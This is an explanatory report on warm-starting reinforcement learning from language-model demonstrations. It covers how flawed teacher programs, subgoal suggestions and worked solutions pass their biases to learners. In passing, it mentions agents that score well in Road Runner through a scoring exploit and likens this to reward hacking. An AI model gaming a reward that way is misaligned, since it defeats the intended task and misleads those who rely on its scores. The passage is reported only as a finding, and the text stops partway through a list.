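# Warm-starting reinforcement learning from language-model demonstrations, and how inherited bias persists

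## What it means to warm-start reinforcement learning from language

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result. Training then makes actions that led to high reward more likely. The method has produced superhuman game players and is now a common stage in teaching language models to reason. Its main weakness is that a learner starting from nothing may need millions of attempts before it does anything useful. The usual remedy is a warm start, in which the learner begins with some knowledge of the task, often copied from examples of someone else doing it, and then improves by reward. Large language models have made such examples easy to get, because a model can write a plan, a control program or a worked solution in seconds. However, the examples also contain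 mistakes and odd habits, which the learner copies along with the useful knowledge.

### The key, the door and the box

The main test in Kadkol and Wong's (2026) *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* is a small puzzle from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds for testing learning programs. An agent is in a room with a key and a locked door, and a box lies in the next room. The agent has to find the key, pick it up, unlock the door, put the key down and fetch the box. Kadkol and Wong divide this task into eight sub-skills. The agent sees only the seven-by-seven patch of squares around it, so much of the task is searching.

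At each step the agent turns, moves forward, picks something up, drops it or operates the door. Its policy, here a small neural network, gives the probability of each action in each situation. An episode is one run of the task, which ends when the agent picks up the box or runs out of time. Farama Foundation's *Unlock Pickup*, the documentation for a version of the puzzle, gives the reward as 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for success and 0 for failure. An agent that picks up the box halfway through its time gets 0.55. An agent that unlocks the door but runs out of time one square short of the box gets 0, the same as an agent that only spins on the spot.

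The agent's aim, in the standard formulation that Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, set out, is to maximise the return

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{k+1},$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A value function estimates this sum in advance. For a competent policy, holding the key in front of the door has a high value, although the reward at that moment is zero. The learner in Kadkol and Wong's experiments is a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$. It adjusts each estimate towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. Value spreads backwards this way, from the box to the door and from the door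 to the key.

Until the agent first succeeds, every episode returns zero reward, so there is nothing to spread to earlier steps and no reason to prefer walking towards the key to walking into a wall. The first success can take a very long time. Suppose random actions complete each of the eight sub-skills one time in five. The agent would then complete all eight in about one episode in 390,000. Real sub-skills are neither independent nor equally hard, but random exploration fails when the reward is sparse because the probabilities multiply. Without help, Kadkol and Wong's DQN agent stayed near zero throughout training.

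### Copying a teacher, and where copying stops

A teacher can supply the missing successes. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and actions, or a written solution, that the learner can imitate. For language models the imitation stage goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the two objectives side by side:

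$$\text{SFT:}\quad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

$$\text{RL:}\quad \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

$x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable weights $\theta$. In the first line, the responses come from the data set $D$, and training raises their probability. In the second line, the policy generates the responses, and the reward $r$ scores them.

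The first line contains no reward, so it doesn't distinguish a teacher's good moves from its blunders. If the teacher walks in a circle before picking up the key, a perfect imitator does too. Most imitators do worse than the teacher, because a small copying error leads them into a situation the teacher never visited, where the demonstrations don't show what to do, and the errors compound. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, trained networks purely to copy a human player on 42 Atari games, and the networks scored below the human on every one.

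Warm-starting therefore combines the two methods. The learner first learns to reach the box by imitation, then learns a shorter route from reward. The handoff is the point at which reward takes over, and the prior is the set of preferences the learner has at that point. Ideally the prior has coverage, meaning that it gives some probability to the behaviour that success requires.

### A separate agent, or another language model

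Two different kinds of learner now start this way. In the grid world, the language model teaches a separate control agent. Kadkol and Wong had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write a short program, an advice policy, that recommends an action in each situation. They ran the program to collect demonstrations and trained the DQN agent on those before letting it learn from reward. The language model itself does not learn. Cao and colleagues describe four roles a language model can play for a reinforcement learner (information processor, reward designer, decision-maker and generator), and teaching of this kind is closest to the decision-maker role.

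In the other setting, the learner is also a language model. A larger model writes worked solutions, the learner is trained on them with SFT, and reinforcement learning follows, often with a reward that checks only the final answer. Jiang and colleagues describe this order as the usual one. They say a teacher is needed because smaller models trained only on web text generally lack step-by-step reasoning of their own. The puzzle fits this setting fairly well. The situation is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of one), and the box is the correct answer. When the reward checks only the final answer, a solution with nine correct steps earns nothing if a mistake in the tenth makes the answer wrong.

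Both settings depend on a teacher for early success, and both can filter the teacher's demonstrations by outcome. Kadkol and Wong's simpler method discards failed episodes, just as a language-model trainer can discard solutions with wrong answers. Such a filter still keeps episodes that take a pointless detour before reaching the box and solutions that happen to reach the right number through a bad argument.

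The settings differ in where the prior comes from and in how the agent explores. A control network with random initial weights gets its prior only from its teacher. A language model already has tendencies from pretraining, and the demonstrations make some stronger and others weaker, so when a tendency persists through reinforcement learning, it is harder to tell whether it came from pretraining or the demonstrations. Kadkol and Wong's agent takes a few random actions throughout training, so it occasionally does something that neither it nor its teacher would have chosen. A language model usually explores by sampling its own responses, so a method to which it gives a negligible probability may never come up, and reward cannot reinforce a response that was never sampled. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that designers of SFT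 methods have begun to plan for this by accepting weaker imitation to preserve alternatives for the later stage.

### From Go to DeepSeek-R1

Warm starts are older than language-model teachers. The best-known case is AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network on 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. They copied its weights into a second network, which then played earlier versions of itself and received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The second network beat the first in more than 80% of their games, but the weaker, human-imitating network was the better source of candidate moves for AlphaGo's search. The team guessed that this was because humans choose from a diverse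 set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one, which would mean that training on reward made the policy narrower as well as stronger.

AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warned that expert data may "impose a ceiling" on a system that learns from it, and their results seem to vindicate the warning. A network that imitated human games started out stronger, but the self-taught program passed it within 24 hours. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credited a method "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

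The results do not quite establish that. The 24-hour race compared reinforcement learning with imitation alone. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent because it started from human games and then trained with the same algorithm as Zero. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. But Master also used handcrafted features and fast simulated playouts, so we can't tell from the match how much of the gap came from the human start. Go is also unusually well suited to learning from scratch. Two players moving at random still finish a game and one of them wins, so self-play yields a usable reward from the first day, whereas an agent acting at random behind a locked door earns no reward.

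In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) worked on problems much closer to the running example of the locked door, including a maze of keys and doors. A policy sketch is an ordered list of subtask names. For the locked door it might be "get key, open door, get box", with no instructions for carrying out each step. The learner keeps a separate subpolicy for each name, runs them in the listed order, and moves on when the current one chooses a special stop action. Tasks that share a subtask name share its subpolicy, so what the agent learns about getting wood to make planks also helps it make sticks. The reward came only at the end, and on tasks of four or five subtasks an agent with a random policy "essentially never discovers the reward signal", so training began with short sketches and moved to longer ones. A sketch contains few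 details that could be wrong, but it fixes the number and order of the stages, so the learner cannot simply rearrange a bad plan.

Hester and colleagues gave their learner much more. A human played each Atari game between three and twelve times, and the network trained on the recordings before it played at all. Part of that training was a loss that pushes the demonstrator's action $a_E$ above the alternatives:

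$$J_E(Q)=\max_{a}\left[Q(s,a)+l(a_E,a)\right]-Q(s,a_E)$$

The margin $l$ is zero for the demonstrator's own action and 0.8 for any other, so the loss is zero only when the estimated value of $a_E$ exceeds that of every other action by at least 0.8. Without this loss, nothing would constrain the network's estimates for the many actions the human never tried, and arbitrary high values for those actions would spread through its other estimates. Once the agent began to play, it kept the demonstrations in memory permanently and applied the margin loss only to them.

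Over the first million steps, this learner outscored a strong DQN variant without demonstrations on 41 of the 42 games, and the variant needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The learner also beat the best human demonstration in 14 games, including Road Runner. In that game it led the DQN variant for the first 36 million steps and matched it from then on, even though human examples would be expected to mislead it. Agents usually master Road Runner through a scoring exploit quite unlike human play, which is close to what is now called reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task).

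Language models got their own version in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company first trained a related model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning with no SFT. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, recounts that simple rules rewarded correct answers and the right format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. Its name recalls AlphaGo Zero, though R1-Zero started from a pretrained language model rather than from scratch.

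For R1, the developers added a "cold start", which despite its name is a warm start as this report uses the term. They fine-tuned the base model on a small set of long worked solutions. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) puts the number in the thousands and says the purpose was to avoid instability early in reinforcement learning. Some of the solutions came from R1-Zero and were filtered and, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), corrected by human annotators. The developers' own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adds that language models rewrote and polished examples, and that the team preferred solutions that begin by making sense of the problem and later check their own work. It also reports that R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". The cold-start examples are a plausible source of this difference, although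 R1 later went through another round of supervised fine-tuning. A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on pronoun choice, so reinforcement learning can leave such a habit in place.

### When a head start becomes a limit

Pronouns are harmless. The rest of the subject concerns when the initial advantage persists as a limit, and Kadkol and Wong's appendices contain one example in which it does and one in which it doesn't.

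Bad advice sometimes does no lasting harm. The two researchers wrote bad, good and best advice programs by hand for each of several tasks, to mimic the range of quality they had seen from language models. On a simpler puzzle that ends once the door is unlocked, learners that started from each of the three reached similar returns within a million steps, so the quality of the advice affected little beyond the early part of the learning curve.

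Recovery can also be slow. In another experiment, agents were warm-started from a correct program for the full key-door-box task in which one sub-skill had been replaced with random actions. Most of these agents began well because they were reproducing the teacher's behaviour. Their performance then fell to near zero between half a million and a million steps, as new updates overwrote the copied behaviour before the agents had learned anything better. By two million steps, they had recovered to between 0.4 and 0.7 and were still improving.

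The bad hand-written program on the full task gave the worst result. It didn't check whether the agent was carrying the key, so it might try the door before getting the key. Its learner scored almost nothing for half a million steps and then levelled off near 0.1, while the learners with better programs started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept rising.

A finite experiment cannot prove that this plateau is permanent lock-in, although it looks like it. Strictly, lock-in means that better behaviour exists but no amount of further training by the same method would reach it. This agent still acted at random on one step in forty late in training, so in principle it would eventually try everything. That may take longer than any training budget allows, though, and some networks also lose plasticity after heavy imitation, which makes them harder to train. The term entrenched prior bias therefore covers both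 permanent lock-in and long delay. It means a faulty or narrow preference that survives reward-based training, or greatly delays it, although better behaviour exists.

Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the curve is still rising when training stops, and whether a similar learner with a different start does better under the same reward. For the plateau, the results from learners with better programs settle the second question, but settling the first would require a longer run. How much the bad program held its learner back also depends on the comparison. It did so relative to a better teacher, but hardly at all relative to having no teacher, since an agent without one stayed near zero for most of training on the same task.

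## How a language model produces demonstrations, sketches and advice

Kadkol and Wong wrote their worst advice program by hand but modelled it on mistakes they had seen a language model make. The mistakes a model makes depend a good deal on the kind of help it produces. It can record itself doing the task, write a program that does the task, name subgoals and leave the actions to the learner, or state preferences directly. If the learner is also a language model, the model helping it can write full solutions.

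| Form of guidance | What the model receives | What it returns | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, one at a time | The current situation in words | The next action | Invalid actions; sticking to an early choice |
| Program (advice policy) | A task description and a programming language | Code that picks an action in any situation | Looping, oscillating, subgoals in the wrong order |
| Subgoals (sketch) | The current situation and the available actions | Phrases such as "chop tree" | Plausible goals that are impossible; necessary goals left out |
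| Probabilities over actions | The options and their features | A probability for each option | Overconfidence |
| Simulated user preferences | A description of a person and some options | The option that person would choose | Consistent differences from real people |
| Written solutions | A problem | Reasoning steps and an answer | A right answer from faulty steps |

### Actions, one at a time

The simplest way to get a demonstration is to let the language model play the game and record what it does. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) describes such a set-up for Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. At every step, software describes the nearby terrain, resources and creatures in text. The model replies with an action, also in text, which the software translates into a game command.

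Some replies are not valid actions. *BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of three invalid actions when a model tried to book a flight on a test website without examples. These are easy to catch because the website returns an error. A subtler fault appears in bandit problems, which are repeated choices between options whose rewards the player has to discover. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that models turned small accidental asymmetries into stable preferences that barely changed with new evidence. Every action in such a demonstration is valid, but the learner sees one option repeatedly and too little of the others.

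Asking a model for every action is also slow. *HuGo* (2026) points out that a language model can't produce commands as fast as a humanoid robot needs them, but code the model wrote beforehand can.

### Writing a program in RLang

Kadkol and Wong's advice programs are written in RLang, a small language for describing partial knowledge of a task to a reinforcement learner. Their prompt contained RLang's grammar and some annotated example programs. It then described the task's objective, what the agent observes, which actions it can take and, optionally, a strategy in plain words.

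The model replied with features and rules. A feature turns the observation into a fact. The agent's seven-by-seven view reaches the program as a grid of numbers in which square (3, 5) is always the one directly ahead, so a feature for "key ahead" returns 1 if that square holds a key and 0 otherwise. Another feature scans the whole view for a key. The rules turn these facts into actions. For the puzzle that ends once the door is unlocked, the condensed program that Kadkol and Wong print comes to this:

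1. If an open door is directly ahead, move forward.
2. If a closed or locked door is directly ahead, operate it.
3. If the key is directly ahead, pick it up.
4. If the key is in view, turn towards it if it is directly to the left or right. Otherwise move forward, or turn right if something is in the way.
5. If the door is in view, do the same for the door.
6. Otherwise explore: turn right at a wall, move forward into an empty square, and turn left at anything else.

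At each step the agent follows the first rule that applies.

The two researchers then ran each program and watched. If it failed or behaved oddly, they described the problem in plain language and asked the model for another version. An empty room with a goal square took one attempt, and the longest task, a key-door-box puzzle with an object blocking the door, took about six. The paper describes the human effort as "effectively" nothing, which slightly understates it, because the researchers had to watch the agent fail and work out what was wrong. Their corrections also gave the model information from the task that it did not otherwise have.

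### Why sensible rules go round in circles

Some of the model's programs repeated the same closed path through the room, and others oscillated between a few actions without making progress. Kadkol and Wong also list sub-skills that were missing or in the wrong order. Because many rules interact, they don't trace these failures to particular rules, but examples are easy to construct from the printed program.

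If the agent faces an obstacle between it and the key, rule 4 turns it right. The key is now directly to its left, so rule 4 turns it back to face the obstacle, and it keeps turning right and left until time runs out. The program has no memory, so whenever the agent returns to an earlier position in an unchanged room, it must repeat what it did last time. This can also trap it in a loop over a longer path.

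Subgoals can also go wrong through an even simpler error in logic. The printed program, like the bad hand-written one, never checks whether the agent is carrying the key. If the door comes into view but the key does not, rule 5 takes the agent to the door and rule 2 makes it try the lock for the rest of the episode. The program could have avoided this, since the better hand-written programs checked for the key using the same view.

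Looping and oscillating have more to do with missing information. The program has 49 squares to go on and no record of where the agent has been. A model can write a program that keeps such a record. In *HuGo*, the generated code may carry an internal state $m_t$ from one step to the next,

$$(a_t, m_t)=\pi(o_t, m_{t-1}),$$

where $o_t$ is the current observation and $a_t$ the command. The state could store which stage of the task the robot has reached, for instance.

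In the grid world, the model wrote an optimal policy for the whole key-door-box task when Kadkol and Wong let its program read the full state of the grid and supplied ready-made functions such as "go to this object". Those functions handled the navigation, which is where the other programs got stuck, so the comparison doesn't show how much the fuller view contributed by itself.

When the model writes the program, it also lacks information about how the robot's body and low-level controller will respond to commands, because the HuGo prompt describes only the task. Reasonable-looking logic then fails because the robot misses its target position, makes contact in an unexpected way or switches stages at the wrong moment.

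Running the program reveals such problems, and newer methods need less human help to interpret the results. In *Iterative Policy Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (2026), the model also writes code to analyse the recorded runs and find where the program's structure needs changing. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) left the person out entirely. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the state space, action space and reward function as Python code, but no description of how the environment responds to actions. In the main experiments, the model wrote ten candidate programs per round, received the results of the best one, and wrote a short reflection before trying again.

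These programs matched or beat the best standard reinforcement learning method in 15 of 19 environments, although the standard methods had to start from scratch. In randomly generated grid worlds, the programs estimated the effects of actions from earlier runs and used a planning algorithm to find a route, rather than simply following walls. They did worse than the standard methods on simulated robots that need a torque for every joint, but did well on robot arms where each action moved the hand, so their weakness seems to be fine motor control rather than robotics in general. One program reproduced a maze layout from public documentation, so the researchers had to switch to a custom maze.

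### Naming subgoals

A sketch requires less of the language model, which only has to suggest what is worth doing. The best-known early example is ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), which Du, Watkins and colleagues introduced in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023). They used a modified version of Crafter that let the agent attempt nonsensical actions such as eating a zombie. At each step, they gave the language model Codex a description of the agent's situation, a list of verbs and the question "What do you do?", then used its suggestions as goals for the agent.

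The reward for a goal $g$ came from comparing it with a caption $c$ of what the agent had just done. A sentence encoder $E$ turned both into vectors, and the reward was their cosine similarity if it exceeded a threshold $T$:

$$r(c,g)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{E(c)\cdot E(g)}{\lVert E(c)\rVert\,\lVert E(g)\rVert} & \text{if this is above } T\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When there were several suggestions, the agent received the reward for the closest match, and it could receive a reward for each goal only once per episode.

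About 65% of Codex's suggestions were sensible and achievable. Another 14% didn't fit the situation, 16% went against common sense, and 5% were impossible in the game, such as building a house. Acting in the game filtered out some of the bad suggestions. Of the goals that earned a reward, none were impossible and only 1% didn't fit the situation, but 32% went against common sense, twice their share of the original suggestions.

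Even so, the agents unlocked about six achievements per episode, compared with fewer than three for agents that only sought novelty and nine for an agent with perfect goals. Codex's more serious error was that it never suggested making a wood pickaxe. A silly suggestion wastes some of the agent's time, but if the model never suggests a necessary skill, the agent gets no reward for it and, as Du and colleagues warn, may never learn it.

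*Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Teng and colleagues, 2025) also uses Crafter, but its method supplies the missing knowledge first. A large model uses the paper that introduced the game and part of its source code to build a graph of subgoals and their prerequisites. A wooden sword, for example, requires wood and a table. During play, a smaller model proposes several plans, a second copy criticises them and a third writes the final plan of three subgoals. The system also records how often the agent achieves each planned subgoal, so later plans can favour those it can achieve.

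After a million steps, this method scored 17.6% on Crafter's standard measure, a kind of average success rate over 22 achievements. Without the information about the game, the score fell to 13.1%, slightly below the 14.9% of a reinforcement learner with no language model, though the margins of error overlap. Removing the critic, so that the planner's output went straight to the model that rewrites plans, lowered the score almost as much, to 13.9%. A single model that had all the game knowledge and did no rewriting scored 15.4%, so letting a model revise its own plans without outside criticism appears to have made them worse. The method's obvious drawback is that most tasks don't come with readable source code.

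### Exploring first and finding the task afterwards

A web agent has a similar problem, because a model can't tell from a page's text whether a date box accepts typing or needs a click on a pop-up calendar. BAGEL's solution is to explore before deciding what the task was. The model clicks around without any instruction, producing a trajectory $\tau^0$ (a record of situations and actions). The same model, with a different prompt, then writes an instruction $g$ that the trajectory could have been carrying out. The agent tries to follow that instruction from the start, and the cycle repeats:

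$$g^t\sim p_{\text{label}}(\cdot\mid\tau^t),\qquad \tau^{t+1}\sim p_{\text{agent}}(\cdot\mid g^t).$$

Suppose the aimless clicks opened a calendar and landed on the 14th. The label might be "choose the 14th", and the second attempt would go directly to that date. Each round favours behaviour that the website permits and that can be described briefly. The cycle stops after five rounds, or earlier if the model, given a third prompt, judges that the instruction and trajectory match.

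Murty and colleagues used the resulting demonstrations as examples in the agent's prompt and did not train on them. On ten difficult web tasks, the average score rose from 46.8 to 61.0, and with only one round of labelling it reached 53.0. Invalid actions in flight booking fell from 3.0 to 0.6. However, the model had accepted some of its own incorrect demonstrations, and when the researchers removed these by hand, the score rose by another seven points.

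*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) compares several successors. NNetNav and Explorer still infer the task from the agent's exploration, while Go-Browse and InSTA, which covers 150,000 websites, set the task before the agent acts. Success criteria can then be written in advance, so the judge doesn't have to rely only on the agent's behaviour. Teacher model quality mattered more than any other factor in the study.

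### Probabilities and imaginary users

A model can also state a prior directly, as a probability for each action. The clearest measurements come from predicting people's choices rather than from controlling an agent. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) asked a model for the probability that a particular person would pick each option in seven surveys. On choices between a petrol and an electric car, the option it rated most likely was correct 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss. It was also overconfident. Its log-loss, a measure that penalises confident errors, was 1.16, whereas giving each option a 50% probability would score 0.69.

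The researchers did better by asking for quantities people normally talk about, such as how many francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. They converted the answers into a vector of weights $\beta$, and the probability of option $j$ with features $x_j$ followed from

$$P(j)=\frac{\exp(x_j^\top\beta)}{\sum_l \exp(x_l^\top\beta)}.$$

On journeys in London, this raised accuracy from 44% to 62%, but the overconfidence remained. When the researchers also asked for a plausible range around each quantity, they had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before the learner picked up new evidence as fast as it did with a simple default. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026), which considers predicted clicks on news articles, also calls such predictions noisy, inconsistent and poorly calibrated.

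A language model can simulate people's preferences by making choices for them rather than giving probabilities. In *Jump Start or False Start?*, Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave several language models descriptions of survey respondents and had the models choose for them, for example between two hypothetical Covid-19 vaccines. They trained a recommender on thousands of these choices before giving it any real ones. With 10,000 choices from GPT-4o, the recommender made 11.5% fewer mistakes than one without this initial training.

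The researchers then corrupted the choices on purpose. Random replacements weakened the benefit but did not turn it into clear harm, whereas reversing choices erased the benefit at around 40% and did damage from 50% upwards. In a survey about leisure travel, the uncorrupted choices of one model, Qwen 3, already made the recommender 1% to 3% worse. Their analysis explains why. If $\theta_{\text{real}}$ stands for people's actual preferences and $\Delta$ for the gap between simulated and actual ones, then, leaving random noise aside, the recommender's starting estimate $\theta_0$ is off by

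$$\theta_0-\theta_{\text{real}}=(M-I)\,\theta_{\text{real}}+M\Delta.$$

As simulated data accumulate, the matrix $M$ approaches the identity $I$, so the first term disappears and the second approaches $\Delta$, the full gap. More data from the same model makes up for scarce data and averages out random error, but it doesn't remove a consistent difference between the model and real people, and it makes that difference harder for the recommender to unlearn.

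### Written solutions

A program can often check the answer to a worked solution, but checking the steps is harder. The auditing instructions in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) list flaws that a solution can have even when its answer is right: guesses, skipped steps, bad logic, bad arithmetic and misused theorems.

How common such flaws are depends heavily on what counts as one. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had a panel of models inspect another model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. Solutions with the right answer averaged about one defect each, including 0.17 that the panel considered fatal. Solutions with the wrong answer averaged almost five, including 2.3 fatal ones. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), 24 of 237 solutions had a right answer and an error somewhere in the reasoning, but only two of those 24 lacked a valid argument for the answer. A strict auditor would count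 both a lucky guess and a mistake that the model corrects partway through, although the two are quite different.

### What an outcome filter keeps and loses

The standard defence against bad demonstrations is to keep only the successful ones. For language models this goes by the name of rejection sampling fine-tuning. As *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) formalises it, the teacher writes a set $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ of solutions to problem $x$, and the trainer keeps

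$$\mathcal{Y}^+(x)=\{y\in\mathcal{Y}(x)\mid \operatorname{corr}(y)=1\},$$

the solutions with a correct final answer. In the grid world, such a filter discards any episode in which the agent circles the room until time runs out, so it does remove the most visible failures.

Filtering solutions by success works least well on hard problems. If a teacher guesses on four-option questions it can't work out, about 3% of the solutions that pass the filter are lucky guesses when it can solve 90% of the questions, and 69% are when it can solve only 10%. Similarly, when Kadkol and Wong replaced the door-opening step of a good program in the grid world with random actions, the program still earned about 0.88, because an agent pressing buttons at random in front of a door soon opens it. A filter on success would let most of those episodes through.

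Solutions from different models can differ in soundness even when they all reach the right answer. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audited a model's medical reasoning before and after it learned from another model's solutions. On questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of faulty steps rose from 22% to 38%, excluding uncertain steps.

The filter also throws away good material, because an agent can do nearly everything right and fail at the end. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, in 20 runs checked by hand, at most 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) also reports useful actions in GPT-4's failed attempts. If every attempt at a problem fails, the problem drops out of the training data, so the learner gets no demonstrations where it most needs them. Discarding failures was still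 the usual practice for coding agents in August 2026, according to *FailForge* (2026).

Changing the goal can turn a failed run into a valid demonstration. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) has a language model write an instruction that matches what the agent achieved, much as BAGEL does for aimless exploration. Human raters accepted about 97% of the new labels on one set of web tasks, and relabelling 3,000 runs cost about three dollars. However, the new examples show things the agent could already do, and the original task still has no demonstration. Other methods judge the individual steps and keep the good ones.

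A filter that evaluates one demonstration at a time also can't detect what is missing from the collection. All of BAGEL's flight-booking demonstrations were for flights in December. Each could have been a good example of booking a flight, but the dates in the test instructions were spread much more evenly over the year.

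## How demonstrations enter the learner and how much training they save

A gap in the demonstrations, like BAGEL's missing flight dates, can cost a great deal, because when reward comes only at the end, a learner has to get every decision right in a single attempt before it learns anything. Suppose a task takes ten decisions with four options each, and only one sequence earns the reward. Random choice succeeds once in $4^{10}$ attempts. A prior changes these odds enormously, in either direction:

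| Probability of the correct option | Attempts per success |
|---|---|
| 0.25 at all ten decisions | 1,048,576 |
| 0.8 at all ten | about 9 |
| 0.8 at nine, 0.01 at one | about 745 |
| 0.8 at nine, 0 at one | never succeeds |

A teacher that is wrong one time in five at every step still cuts the search by a factor of more than 100,000. If it is just as good at nine steps but gives the right choice almost no probability at the tenth, the search takes 80 times as long as it would with the first teacher. The average quality of the advice therefore matters less than its worst step, which is why this literature discusses coverage so often.

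The last row assumes that the learner acts only on its prior. An agent that also acts at random one step in forty, as Kadkol and Wong's does late in training, picks the missing option about once in 160 visits, so the "never" in that row becomes roughly one attempt in 1,400. A language model doesn't take these extra random actions. Its probabilities are never exactly zero, but one in a billion is effectively zero in any realistic training run.

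### Copying actions, copying values, or keeping the teacher

The most direct way to train a learner on demonstrations is to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrated actions, which for a control agent is called behaviour cloning. Its loss is the SFT loss with an observation $o$ in place of the prompt and the teacher's action $a$ in place of the response, so it sums $-\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o)$ over the demonstrations. If the teacher always took the same action in some situation, the loss is smallest when the learner gives that action a probability of 1 and every other action 0. If that action was a mistake, perfect imitation therefore produces the last row of the table. One of Kadkol and Wong's methods guards against this by subtracting $\alpha_H H(\pi_\theta)$ from the loss, where $H$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The loss then favours policies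 that leave some probability on other actions.

In *The Blindfolded Controller*, Khan, Dixit and colleagues (2026) show that imitating a single demonstration can shorten training. Their teacher is a "decision model", which reads a written description of a situation and returns a probability for each listed option, without generating text. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they trained a small network to imitate one landing, then trained it further with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The network reached an average return of 200 after 216,000 steps, while PPO from scratch did not reach it in a million. The teacher landed safely in 18 of 20 episodes and the trained network in all 20. Across seven tasks, the warm-started agents always beat PPO from scratch, and they beat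 their teacher on five.

Their method can also use DAgger, which queries the teacher for the action it would take in situations the student's own errors led to. This addresses the compounding mistakes that make students trained only by imitation worse than their teachers. Querying a human expert this way is tedious and expensive, but a language model is available at any time.

A learner such as DQN has no separate policy to clone, because it acts on estimated values. Kadkol and Wong pretrain those estimates on the recorded transitions, using

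$$L=\big(y-Q(o_t,a_t)\big)^2+\lambda\big(y_n-Q(o_t,a_t)\big)^2,$$

where $y$ is DQN's usual one-step target and $y_n$ looks $n$ steps ahead:

$$y_n=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n-1}+\gamma^n\max_{a}Q(o_{t+n},a).$$ If an episode takes 40 steps and only the last one earns a reward, one-step targets have to pass the news back through 39 links before the first move gains any value. With $n=10$ it takes about four.

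This loss has no imitation term, but the recordings contain only the teacher's actions, so training raises only those actions' values and the pretrained agent tends to repeat them, including the mistakes. Kadkol and Wong's other method, value warm start, avoids this by giving every action in a situation the same initial value. The benefit was largest on the puzzles with keys and doors, where an agent rarely succeeds by chance. In an empty room with a goal square, the warm-started agent still got close to the best possible return much earlier than plain DQN, despite a drop when online training began.

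The remaining route keeps the language model around during reinforcement learning, as a prior over actions, $p_{\text{LLM}}(a\mid s)$. The learner then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]-\alpha\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{LLM}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}$$

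is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. The learner pays heavily for choosing an action that the language model considers nearly impossible, and infinitely for one it gives no probability at all. After cloning or value pretraining, the learner can drift away from its teacher as soon as reward gives it a reason to. This penalty, by contrast, pulls it back for as long as $\alpha$ stays above zero.

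### Ten episodes from a small model

The plainest test of a language model as a source of training data is LORO, short for "LLM Off-policy pre-train, RL On-policy", from Duong, Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM*. It has three stages:

1. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, plays ten episodes of a task, reasoning in text before each action.
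2. A conventional reinforcement learner trains on the recordings for 1,000 steps without playing.
3. The learner then plays for itself and improves by reward, using only its own new data.

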